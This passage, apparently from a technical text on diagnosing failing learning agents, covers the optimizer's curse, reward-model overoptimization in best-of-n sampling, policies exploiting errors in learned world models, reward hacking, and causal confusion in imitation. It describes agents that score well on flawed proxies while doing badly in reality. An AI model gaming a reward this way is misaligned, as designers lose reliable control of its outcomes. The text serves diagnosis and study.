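If every value rose by the same amount, the agent's choices would not change, but they can get worse when some values are noisier than others, for example because the agent has rarely tried those actions. An investigator looking only at the stored values could easily mistake the result for a goal error, since each value combines reward with prediction. Running the policy and adding up the rewards it receives helps to distinguish a prediction error from a goal error. If the reward function is unchanged and the returns fall short of the stored values, the estimates were too high.

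Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning reduces the overestimate by keeping two tables of values, each learned from different experience. At each step the algorithm picks one table at random to update. It uses that table to choose the best next action but takes the action's value from the other table. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that this works because, if the second estimate is unbiased and independent of the first, its errors average zero whichever action the first one selects. But the selected action is not always the best one, so double Q-learning can underestimate the best available value.

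### Picking the best of n outputs

*Best-of-n sampling* applies the same kind of selection to language models. The model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The reward model is a learned estimate of how people would score an output, so the highest score is subject to the optimizer's curse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used these to choose among as many as 60,000 responses. As $n$ grew, the gold score of the chosen response rose and then fell, following the curve

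$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model. The quantity under the root is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far selection has moved the distribution of responses away from the model's original one. It is about 6 for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000.

Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues show that if the smaller model's score equals the gold score plus such noise, the expected gold score follows the shrinkage formula. It rises more slowly than the winning score but never declines. So a decline means the noise has some other form or something besides noise is involved.

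More recent work finds both plateaus and declines. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that the improvement grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of human-style comparisons used in training and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further optimization brings no improvement. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises this ceiling by a factor of only about 1.4. They liken the process to choosing among random draws from a normal distribution using only noisy comparisons.

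*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports clear declines in accuracy when a reward model chose among more answers from a small Llama model. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers to choose from. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Penalizing answers that looked unfamiliar to the reward model reduced the declines.

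Unequal noise is one possible cause. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy improves at first and then declines. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

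$$n^\star = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, $n^\star$ is about 260. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, $n^\star$ is only about 7. As in the two-option example, but on a larger scale, the noisier candidates win because their highest scores are higher.

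Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each combination. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Whether accuracy declines as the number of answers grows therefore depends on the reward model and the task, and a reward model that ranks most pairs of answers correctly can still fail when used to choose among thousands.

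### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. Fewer than 1% of those at least 4 standard deviations above the mean reach 5. A *heavy-tailed* distribution produces extreme values far more often, because its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the true values of a model's outputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores match these values except that a glitch adds 100 to one score in every thousand. Accepting only outputs that score at least 2 gives an average true value of about 2.3. Raising the cutoff to 4 lowers the average to about 0.13, barely better than no selection, because almost every output that passes now has a glitched score.

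Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They write the score as $V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error, and ask what happens to the average of $V$ among options that score at least $t$ as $t$ grows. It falls back to the average over all options, as if there had been no selection, under these conditions:

- $V$ and $X$ are independent, and $V$ has a finite mean.
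- $X$ is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger requirement than being heavy-tailed. When two such errors have a very large sum, the cause is almost always one enormous error and not two fairly large ones.
- The tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter than the tail of $X$. Formally, $t^p \Pr(V>t)/\Pr(X>t)$ goes to zero for some $p > 1$.

The average of $V$ among the selected options instead grows without bound if $V$ has no upper limit and is independent of $X$, and the tail of $X$ is light enough. The tail is light enough if, as $t$ grows, the chance of an error above $t+1$ becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above $t$. Normal and bounded errors both meet this condition.

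Developers often try to limit such problems by penalizing KL divergence from the original model during training. Kwa and colleagues show that this may not work if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence by producing extremely high-scoring outputs slightly more often.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses written by a Llama model looked roughly normal, and a search for unusually high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to matter. They concluded that the errors were probably light-tailed too. If light tails alone determined the outcome, more optimization would keep helping, but Gao and colleagues did not see this. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this is because the errors in Gao's models depended on the true value.

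That dependence can matter even when the errors are light-tailed and unbiased. In their counterexample, $V$ is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when $V$ is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the reward model scores the best options perfectly. But very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre options with large positive errors, and the average of $V$ among the selected options goes to zero as selection gets stricter. If the same noise had applied to every option, stricter selection would have kept raising that average.

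A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post by Thomas and Kwa, doubted that errors are ever independent in the cases that matter. The reader argued that smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dummies, and that this failure is nothing like random noise. Another reader objected to the word "catastrophic" because the result is no worse than not selecting at all, and Thomas and Kwa accepted that independent errors cannot make it worse than that. So if an agent's choices are reliably worse than random picks from the same options, independent errors are not the explanation.

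### Re-scoring the winner

An investigator can test for the curse by rescoring the winning option with data that wasn't used to select it. The second score removes the bias for the same reason that double Q-learning's second table does.

1. Recover all the options that the agent compared, along with their scores. The winner's score alone doesn't reveal how much selection took place.
2. Measure the noise by re-scoring a random sample of the options. If the two scores for each option are independent and equally noisy, the noise variance is half the variance of the differences between them.
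3. Predict the drop. For options of similar value and equal noise, it is the standard deviation of the noise times the figure for $n$, such as 2.51 for 100 options. Otherwise, it is the winner's score minus its corrected estimate, which was 5.6 for the noisy option in the earlier example.
4. Re-score the winner with independent data and the same utilities or reward function, and compare the actual drop with the predicted one.

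A single comparison is weak evidence. For the 100 directories, the predicted drop is 25, but individual drops vary around it with a standard deviation of about 11. Averaging over 25 similar decisions reduces the standard deviation to about 2.

The data used to score the chosen option must also be independent of the data used to choose it. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. If there are no new data, an investigator can split the existing data, choose with one part and score with the other, then swap the parts and average the results. This method is called *cross-fitting*. In the simulations in *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), it gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value when the options were nearly equal, but the raw score did better when they were far apart. Choosing with only part of the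 data leads to worse choices, so the agent should still choose with all of it, and the investigator can use the split to check the forecast.

If the drop matches the prediction, ordinary noise explains the inflated score. The investigator then applies the shrinkage formula to all the options, including doing nothing, to see whether the corrected scores would have changed the agent's choice. In the directory case, they would have, so the noise caused the deletion as well as the bad forecast.

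A much larger drop suggests heavy-tailed errors, or errors concentrated in the options that the search favours. Agent A is an example. Accurate usage data would lower its score for the one directory it judged from +4.5 to −23. If its noise had a standard deviation of 10, that would be an error of 2.75 standard deviations. A search can't explain the error because Agent A judged only one option, so the investigator should look for a specific false belief.

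If the score does not drop and the outcome is still bad, the optimizer's curse is not the cause. Agent B, whose belief was already accurate, still scores deletion at +4 after any amount of new usage data. The score would also stay the same if both sets of data supported the same false belief, so a stable score does not prove a goal error.

The investigator can also repeat the check with smaller and larger sets of options. If the winner's independent score keeps rising with $n$, but more slowly than the score the agent used, independent normal noise of the same size for every option is enough to explain the gap. If the independent score starts to fall as $n$ grows, such noise is not enough, and the investigator should compare the noise in the winning options with the noise in the rest.

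## Checking whether an agent exploits errors in its learned model

Re-scoring the winner with fresh data reveals random noise in its score. This helps less when an agent learns a model of its environment and then optimizes a policy inside that model. If the model wrongly predicts that an action is safe, scoring the policy again in the same model repeats the error and gives the same inflated result. A policy also affects which states the agent visits, so optimization can steer the agent towards states where the model is too optimistic.

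*Model exploitation* means preferring one policy to another because of errors in the learned model, when the other policy would earn more in reality. To detect it, an investigator has to compare what the model predicts a policy will earn with what it actually earns.

### How a policy finds the errors

Suppose the agent clearing the server learns its model from old logs. The staff who produced the logs deleted only directories that nobody had opened for years, and no deletion caused any harm. The process then runs as follows:

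1. Engineers train the model to predict the result of each recorded action. It learns that deletion is harmless, which is true of every case in the logs.
2. An optimizer tries variations of the staff's policy inside the model and keeps those with a higher predicted return. No real outcomes enter at this stage.
3. Some variations score higher because they really are better. Others score higher because they reach states where the model errs in their favour, such as deleting large directories that people opened yesterday. The optimizer cannot tell these apart.
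4. The new policy takes the agent further from the situations in the logs, where the model has less data and tends to make larger errors. The optimizer continues from there.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states a changed policy visits.

Small errors also compound, because the model predicts several steps ahead by using each predicted state as the input for the next prediction. If each prediction has a 1% chance of going wrong and later errors never cancel earlier ones, a simulated sequence matches reality 90% of the time after 10 steps but only 37% of the time after 100.

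The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002, limits the damage. Let $\delta$ be the model error, meaning the most by which the model misstates the probability of any set of next states, for any state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and the agent knows the reward function, the lemma as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) give it in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* implies that the predicted and true values of any policy differ by at most

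$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. With $\delta = 0.01$, rewards of at most 1 and an effective horizon of 10, the limit is 0.9 out of a possible total reward of 10. With a horizon of 100, the limit is 99 out of a possible 100, so the guarantee is almost useless. Errors in a learned reward function accumulate more slowly. If no reward is wrong by more than 0.01, they add at most 0.1 at a horizon of 10 and 1 at a horizon of 100.

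Nobody can measure $\delta$ for a large model, because it covers every state and action. Luo and colleagues also give a version based on the average error on the training data. It needs an extra term for how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data:

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}$$

Here $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. At a horizon of 10, a divergence of 0.01 makes this term 28, while the largest possible return is 10. The actual error may be much smaller, but the bound gives no useful guarantee once optimization has changed the policy slightly, even if the model predicts its training data perfectly.

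### A game that the agent won only in its model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration in *World Models*, using a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Then they trained a small controller entirely inside this learned game and tested it in the real one.

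In early experiments, the controller found ways to move that stopped the monsters from firing in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the predicting network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how much randomness went into each prediction with a setting called the temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures:

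| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures survived almost to the end of the learned game, but in the real game they did no better than random play, which scores 210. Raising the temperature added randomness to the learned game and made the model's errors harder to exploit. The best controller passed the 750 steps that count as solving the task.

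The top row is not a clear example of exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game did not fire, whatever the controller did. Almost any policy would have scored near the maximum, so the scores gave the optimizer little basis for selecting one over another. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence, because only policies that moved in a particular way benefited from that error. At 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one and the predicted score was too low. A gap between predicted and real scores therefore does not establish exploitation without evidence about how the model ranks policies.

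### Accurate predictions and poor control

Engineers usually judge a learned model by how well it predicts recorded data. They train it to make better next-step predictions in the hope that a controller using it will earn more reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the predictions can improve without the controller earning more reward, a problem they call *objective mismatch*.

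They trained 1,000 models of cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. For each model, they compared its *likelihood*, which measures how probable the model considered the recorded outcomes, with the reward that a controller earned by planning with it. Lambert and colleagues report these correlations:

| Data used to measure likelihood | Cart-pole | Half-cheetah |
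|---|---|---|
| Expert behaviour | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Behaviour of the learning agent | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole range of states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Lambert and colleagues also used a search procedure to adjust one cart-pole model's last layer, which holds about 1% of the parameters. The goal was to make the controller perform worse without reducing the model's likelihood. The controller's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The controller planned similar actions before and after the change, except around the 25th step. The experiment shows that a model with a good likelihood can still make the controller perform badly. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers searched for one deliberately.

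The same problem arises with simulated people. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) observes that researchers mostly judge models of human behaviour by how closely they resemble real people, even when the models are meant for training robots.

Even a correct reward function can fail when the model is flawed. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) uses a simple game in which a ship fires at three targets. Each shot loses 1 point, and a hit earns 10, or 20 for a bullseye. The learned model predicted each pixel from a few neighbouring pixels and could not reproduce the shape of an explosion. The correct reward function checked for explosions of the right shape, so it often gave no points for simulated hits. The planner performed poorly because shooting in its simulations lost points and earned few.

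From outside, such an agent seems to place too little value on hitting targets. Talvitie fixed the problem by retraining the reward function on the flawed images the model produced, pairing each image with the reward the real game gave at the same step. The planner then did about as well as it did with a perfect model. Changing the reward function fixed a failure that began with a false prediction, so we can't tell from a successful fix which part was originally at fault.

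### Robots and a ten-player game

Robot developers now train policies inside video models, which generate the images a camera would record after each action. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows one such model predicting a successful grasp when the real attempt fails. If training rewards the predicted success, it reinforces the actions that led to the real failure.

Jiang and colleagues tracked their policy's success both inside their video model and in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks that stood in for reality. Success in the video model kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. After they retrained the model on recordings of the updated policy, the gap narrowed.

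The source of the recordings mattered more than their number. With 1,500 recordings of the original policy, the trained policy succeeded in 75.8% of attempts, averaged over two groups of tasks. Adding 1,000 more recordings of the original policy raised this to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 of the updated policy instead raised it to 82.5%. The step-by-step account predicts this difference, since the updated policy visits the states where the model most needs correcting.

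Training in an imperfect model can still improve an agent's performance. On a real Franka robot arm, the method of Jiang and colleagues raised average success over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0%, with 30 trials per task. An earlier method with fewer protections against model errors reached 64.5%. In LIBERO, the earlier method raised average success from 40.5% to 50.9%, but success on the longest tasks stayed at 13.8%. Compounding model errors would produce this pattern, but the two methods differ in several ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of those errors.

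The most detailed measurements come from a computer game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy inside a learned model of the game and tested it in real games against a fixed opponent. Each simulated episode lasted 1,400 steps, whereas similar methods typically look ahead 15 to 20 steps.

On the games it had learned from, the model predicted the right number of tower falls, and 71% of its predicted falls were correct. On games played by the trained policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many falls as occurred, and 29% were correct. After 200 steps, its estimates of the heroes' health were worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

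Further training then cut the policy's real wins from about 30 in 60 games to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. The reward inside the model had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins, too weak to be a useful warning. Real kills and deaths followed wins much more closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82, because the policy was learning to avoid fights. Avoiding fights scored well because the model overestimated the experience points that heroes collect in safety and the reward function penalized deaths.

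The model's errors in predicting the game may explain that weak correlation, but so may the training reward, which counted things besides winning. Even a perfect model would not have fixed the reward. Kieto found that dropping the penalty for deaths delayed the collapse by about ten updates, which suggests that the reward function contributed to it.

A controlled comparison shows how much the model contributed to the policy's performance. Kieto trained two copies of the policy in the original model and two in a version retrained on the policy's real games, with the same starting policy, reward function and number of updates. Policies trained in the original model won 49.0% of real games, slightly below the 53% they started with. Those trained in the retrained model won 58.2%. The difference is 9.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 14.7.

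This is a belief-correction test on a learned model, though the correction was only partial. Heroes in the retrained model still died less than half as often as in real games, and the policy still took too many risks in fights, losing 3.3 heroes for each enemy killed. Kieto infers that the policy took these risks because the model understated their danger. Correcting only the death rate would test this explanation, but Kieto has not run that experiment.

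Bad predictions and bad results can also occur together for other reasons. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot system that predicts video along with its actions. In unfamiliar scenes, the system succeeded in 85% of episodes when its predictions were most accurate and 27% when they were least accurate. Some scenes may be harder both to predict and to act in.

Exploitation is sometimes too small to matter. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns in 30 test episodes of swinging up a jointed pendulum, probably because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

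### When two models rank policies differently

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives model exploitation a formal definition. Let $T$ be the true transition function, $\hat T$ the learned one and $J$ a policy's expected return. The two transition functions are *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

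Agent A's two options meet this definition because its model ranks deleting the directory above leaving it alone, when leaving it alone is actually better. The definition depends only on how the model orders policies, so a model that overstates every policy's return by 1,000 is not exploitable.

The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, which means the set includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. Any imperfect model is exploitable on such a set unless it ranks every pair of policies correctly, or all the policies in the set have the same value, either in the model or in reality.

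The proof uses small changes to a policy. At any policy, the real and learned transition functions each have a direction of change that raises the expected return fastest. If the two directions differ, some change raises the return in reality and lowers it in the model. A small step forward and a small step back along that line then give two policies, one with the higher return in reality and the other with the higher return in the model. If the directions agree throughout the open subset, they agree for all policies, because expected return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and its values in a small region determine its values everywhere. The model then ranks every pair of policies correctly.

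The result still holds if the agent is restricted to good policies, because the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best possible contains an open subset, however small the distance. The theorem does not cover a choice from a finite list, such as ten saved versions of a policy. On some finite lists, every possible model gives the same ranking.

The theorem guarantees only that the model misranks some pair of policies. It does not imply that an optimizer will choose a bad policy. Suppose deleting either of two directories is worth −23. The agent's model is right about the second but puts the chance that somebody uses the first at 0.25 instead of 0.3, which makes deleting it worth −17.5. Compare these two policies:

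| Policy | True value | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the first directory with probability 0.5, never the second | −11.5 | −8.75 |
| Delete the second directory with probability 0.45, never the first | −10.35 | −10.35 |
| Leave both alone | 0 | 0 |

The model misranks the first two policies, as the theorem requires. But it correctly ranks leaving both directories alone as the best policy, so an agent that optimizes fully in this model does no harm.

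### How far ahead a model is safe to use

Many reversals are too small to matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if it prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ while reality prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and model error $\delta$, this cannot happen for any pair of policies as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

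$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the safe horizon only about tenfold, to 101 steps.

The formula comes from a sharper version of the simulation lemma. If $h$ is the effective horizon, the error in any policy's predicted value is at most

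$$B = \frac{h(h-1)\delta}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

If the model predicts that one policy is better than another by more than $\varepsilon$, but the other is actually better by more than $\varepsilon$, the errors in the two predicted values must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. At least one of them is then larger than $\varepsilon$, which is impossible if the error bound $B$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The safe horizon is the value of $h$ at which $B$ equals $\varepsilon$.

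With a tolerance of 1, optimizing in the model can still lose more than 1 in real value. For example, the model might rate a policy 0.1 above another that is really 1.5 better, and this would not count as exploitation at that tolerance. Within the safe horizon, however, the loss cannot exceed 2, because the model overestimates the chosen policy's value by at most 1 and underestimates the best policy's value by at most 1. At a horizon of 11 steps, the highest possible return is 11.

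No bound based only on $\delta$ and the horizon could be tighter, but this one is loose in most cases. In two small examples with an effective horizon of 10, the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the bounds were 8.79 and 8.52. The bound is also hard to apply to a large model, because a single state and action for which the model is completely wrong makes $\delta$ equal to 1. At a tolerance of 1, this reduces the safe horizon to 2 steps, even if no good policy ever takes that action in that state.

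### Redescribing a false belief as a wrong reward

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines reward hacking the same way as model exploitation, but with two reward functions instead of two transition functions. Reward hacking is possible if two policies rank in opposite orders under the intended reward and the stated reward. The paper proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking.

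The construction is short. Suppose $\pi$ is really better but the model prefers $\pi'$. Let $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ under the true dynamics, with later visits discounted. Define a new reward function:

$$R'(s,a) = F^{\pi'}(s,a) - F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

This reward function rewards whatever $\pi'$ does more often than $\pi$ and penalizes whatever $\pi'$ does less often, so $\pi'$ earns more reward than $\pi$ even when the agent predicts the world perfectly. For Agent A, it rewards deleting the directory and penalizes leaving the directory alone. An agent with accurate beliefs and this reward function would make the same bad choice.

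The reverse does not hold. Suppose the designers intended to reward the archive command, whatever its consequences, but the stated reward is for the delete command. No false prediction could make an agent with the intended reward choose to delete, since its reward doesn't depend on what happens after the command.

Some wrong reward function can always explain a bad choice, just as Agent D's utilities explained Agent A's choices, so finding one is not evidence of a goal error. A goal error is much better supported if no false prediction could have made the choice look good under the intended reward. The rewritten reward function reproduces the model's mistake about only one pair of policies, and it may rank others quite differently from the model.

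Engineers can use this overlap to compensate for model errors they haven't fixed. Because the learned game awarded too many experience points, Kieto halved the reward for them. Together with other changes to the reward, this raised the win rate in the real game from 5.7% to 33.7%. But if engineers later correct a false prediction, a reward function adjusted to offset it can cause a goal error.

### Comparing predicted and real returns

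*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, recommends testing policies independently in the physical world instead of relying on imagined returns. To turn such a test into a diagnosis, the investigator compares several stages of optimization:

1. Save the policy at regular intervals during training. For an agent that plans without further training, save its plans at several search budgets.
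2. Score every saved policy in the same version of the learned model. If engineers updated the model during training, older policies need new scores, because scores from different models do not show how any one model ranks the policies.
3. Run each policy in the real environment from the same kinds of starting state and for the same length of time. Add up the real return with the same reward function that the model used, and record separately whether the designers would approve of the outcome.
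4. Plot both returns against the amount of optimization.

If the predicted return rises between two saved policies while the real return falls by more than chance would explain, those policies are a reversed pair and the model is exploitable. If both returns rise and the gap between them stays constant, the model is too optimistic but still ranks the policies correctly. If the real return levels off while the predicted return climbs, the model is predicting gains from changes that bring no real benefit.

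Choosing the policy that looks best on the plot reintroduces the optimizer's curse, so measuring the chosen policy's real score requires a fresh test. One of Kieto's policies won 45% of the games used to compare policies but only 34% of new games.

Using the same reward function for both returns separates a false prediction from a wrong reward:

| Predicted return | Real return on the same reward function | Outcome for the designers | Likely fault |
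|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Bad | World model |
| High | High | Bad | Reward function |
| Low | Low | Bad | Optimization found no good policy, or none was available |

In the first row, the reward function may also be wrong, like Agent C's utilities. To check, the investigator replaces the learned model with the true dynamics, where a simulator allows it, and repeats the optimization with the same starting policy and reward function. If the bad behaviour disappears, it depended on the model's errors. If it remains, the reward function is the most likely cause.

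The run in the learned model and the run in the detailed simulator need the same amount of optimization. The simulator is often slower, and an investigator who stops that run early to save time may see the bad behaviour disappear only because the optimizer had less chance to find it. Several runs with different random seeds also help, since a single run can miss the behaviour by chance.

Where no simulator exists, a weaker substitute is to retrain the model on the policy's real behaviour, as in Kieto's comparison. An improvement shows that the model's errors mattered, but any remaining bad behaviour could come from the reward function or from errors still in the model.

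The investigator can find the specific false prediction by starting the model and the real environment in the same state, giving both the same sequence of actions, and looking for the first step at which they differ. Kieto built a tool that does this for each of the game's 206 units. Checking one kind of event at a time revealed errors that did not show up in overall accuracy. Even after retraining, the model produced only 17% as many stuns as the real game, and few of the policy's kills began with a stun.

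## Checking for causal confusion

Comparing predicted with real returns only works if the agent predicts returns, and a policy that learns by imitation may not. In *behavioural cloning*, engineers record an expert at work and train a policy to choose the expert's action in each recorded situation. The policy can still fail through a false assumption about why the expert acted. *Causal confusion* means relying on a feature that accompanied the right action in training but did not cause it.

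### Braking when the light is on

The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Model A sees the road and the dashboard, while model B sees only the road. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both models match the recordings closely, but only B drives well. Model A has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only after braking, so A never starts to brake.

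An invented example shows why training favours the light. Suppose that in every 100 video frames, a pedestrian crosses once and the driver brakes for 20 frames in a row. The light in each frame reflects the previous action, so it turns on and off one frame late. The rule "brake when the light is on" therefore matches the driver in 98 frames. A rule that depends on spotting pedestrians might match in only 95, because pedestrians can be hard to see. Testing on recordings held back from training gives the same ranking, because the light follows the brake there too.

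On the road, the policy's own actions control the light. It starts off and stays off, whether or not there is a pedestrian. Causal inference has a notation for this difference, in which *do*(light off) means that something holds the light off regardless of what the driver does:

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light off}) = \tfrac{1}{80} \approx 0.01, \qquad P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light off})) = 0.20$$

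The first figure is correct for the recordings, where the driver was braking in one of the 80 frames with the light off. The second is how often the driver would brake if the light were broken. Model A uses the first figure where the second applies. This is a belief error, because A wrongly predicts what the driver would do in situations that A creates.

### Giving a policy the previous action

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Agents trained by reinforcement learning provided the expert demonstrations. One policy received the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games was a number printed on the screen. A second policy with the same design learned from the same demonstrations without that input.

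The policies with and without the extra input both had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, the policy without the extra input approached the expert's score. The policy with it needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the extra input reduced both the error on held-out demonstrations and the score in the game.

De Haan and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier experiment in the video game GTA V. A driving policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, but it drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions.

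Statistics from the demonstrations do not reliably identify the misleading feature. In MountainCar, the two true causes of the expert's action had 0.71 and 0.38 bits of mutual information with it, and the previous action had 0.65. An engineer who kept the two most informative features would keep the previous action and drop a true cause. Controlling for the previous state and action doesn't help either. They completely determine the car's current state, so the true causes add almost no information and look irrelevant.

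Because passive statistics fail, the proposed repairs rely on experiments. De Haan and colleagues first train one network to act on any subset of its inputs, by hiding a random subset in each training example and telling the network which inputs are missing. Each subset is a candidate causal graph, a hypothesis about which features the expert responds to. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ candidates, or more than a billion for the 30 features they extracted from Pong's images. They then search for the right candidate in one of two ways:

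- **Expert queries.** They run a mixture of the candidate policies, find the states where the candidates disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. Candidates that match the answers become more likely.
- **Trial runs.** They run candidates in the environment and record the total reward of each. A simple linear model estimates how much each feature helps, so they don't have to try every subset.

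In MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs found the correct features within tens of episodes. In Pong and UpNDown, they raised the score to match that of a policy without the misleading number. Expert queries helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert doesn't perfectly predict reward.

Both repairs need inputs that separate the features. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each one mixed the previous action with the car's state, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

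### Policies that repeat themselves

A driving policy can infer its previous action even when that action isn't an input, because two consecutive video frames show whether the car is moving. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car that waits at a red light and sets off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action gets every frame right except the one where the driver switches from brake to throttle, so it never sets off when it controls the car. They call this the *copycat problem* and expect it when an expert's actions change slowly and the inputs reveal past actions.

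The test measures how well a small network can predict each action from the previous nine. In all six simulated robot tasks tested, the cloned policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's. The prediction error for the cloned policy was about an eighth of the expert's in Hopper and under a third in HalfCheetah, a running robot. Some copycat HalfCheetah agents never moved from their resting position.

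Showing the policy only the current frame prevents copying but also hides useful information, such as speed. In HalfCheetah, removing the earlier frames lowered the reward from 820 to −38. Including them improved the reward in five of the six tasks, so a copycat policy can still do better with earlier frames than without them.

Wen and colleagues instead train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to prevent this. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the policy has no reason to discard information that the two actions share. In Hopper, this increased the policy's error in predicting the expert's actions on held-out data more than tenfold, but raised its reward from 293 to 683. Also limiting how much information the features could carry raised the reward to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. The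 method did not significantly improve performance when the policy worked from images.

### Treating one's own action as evidence

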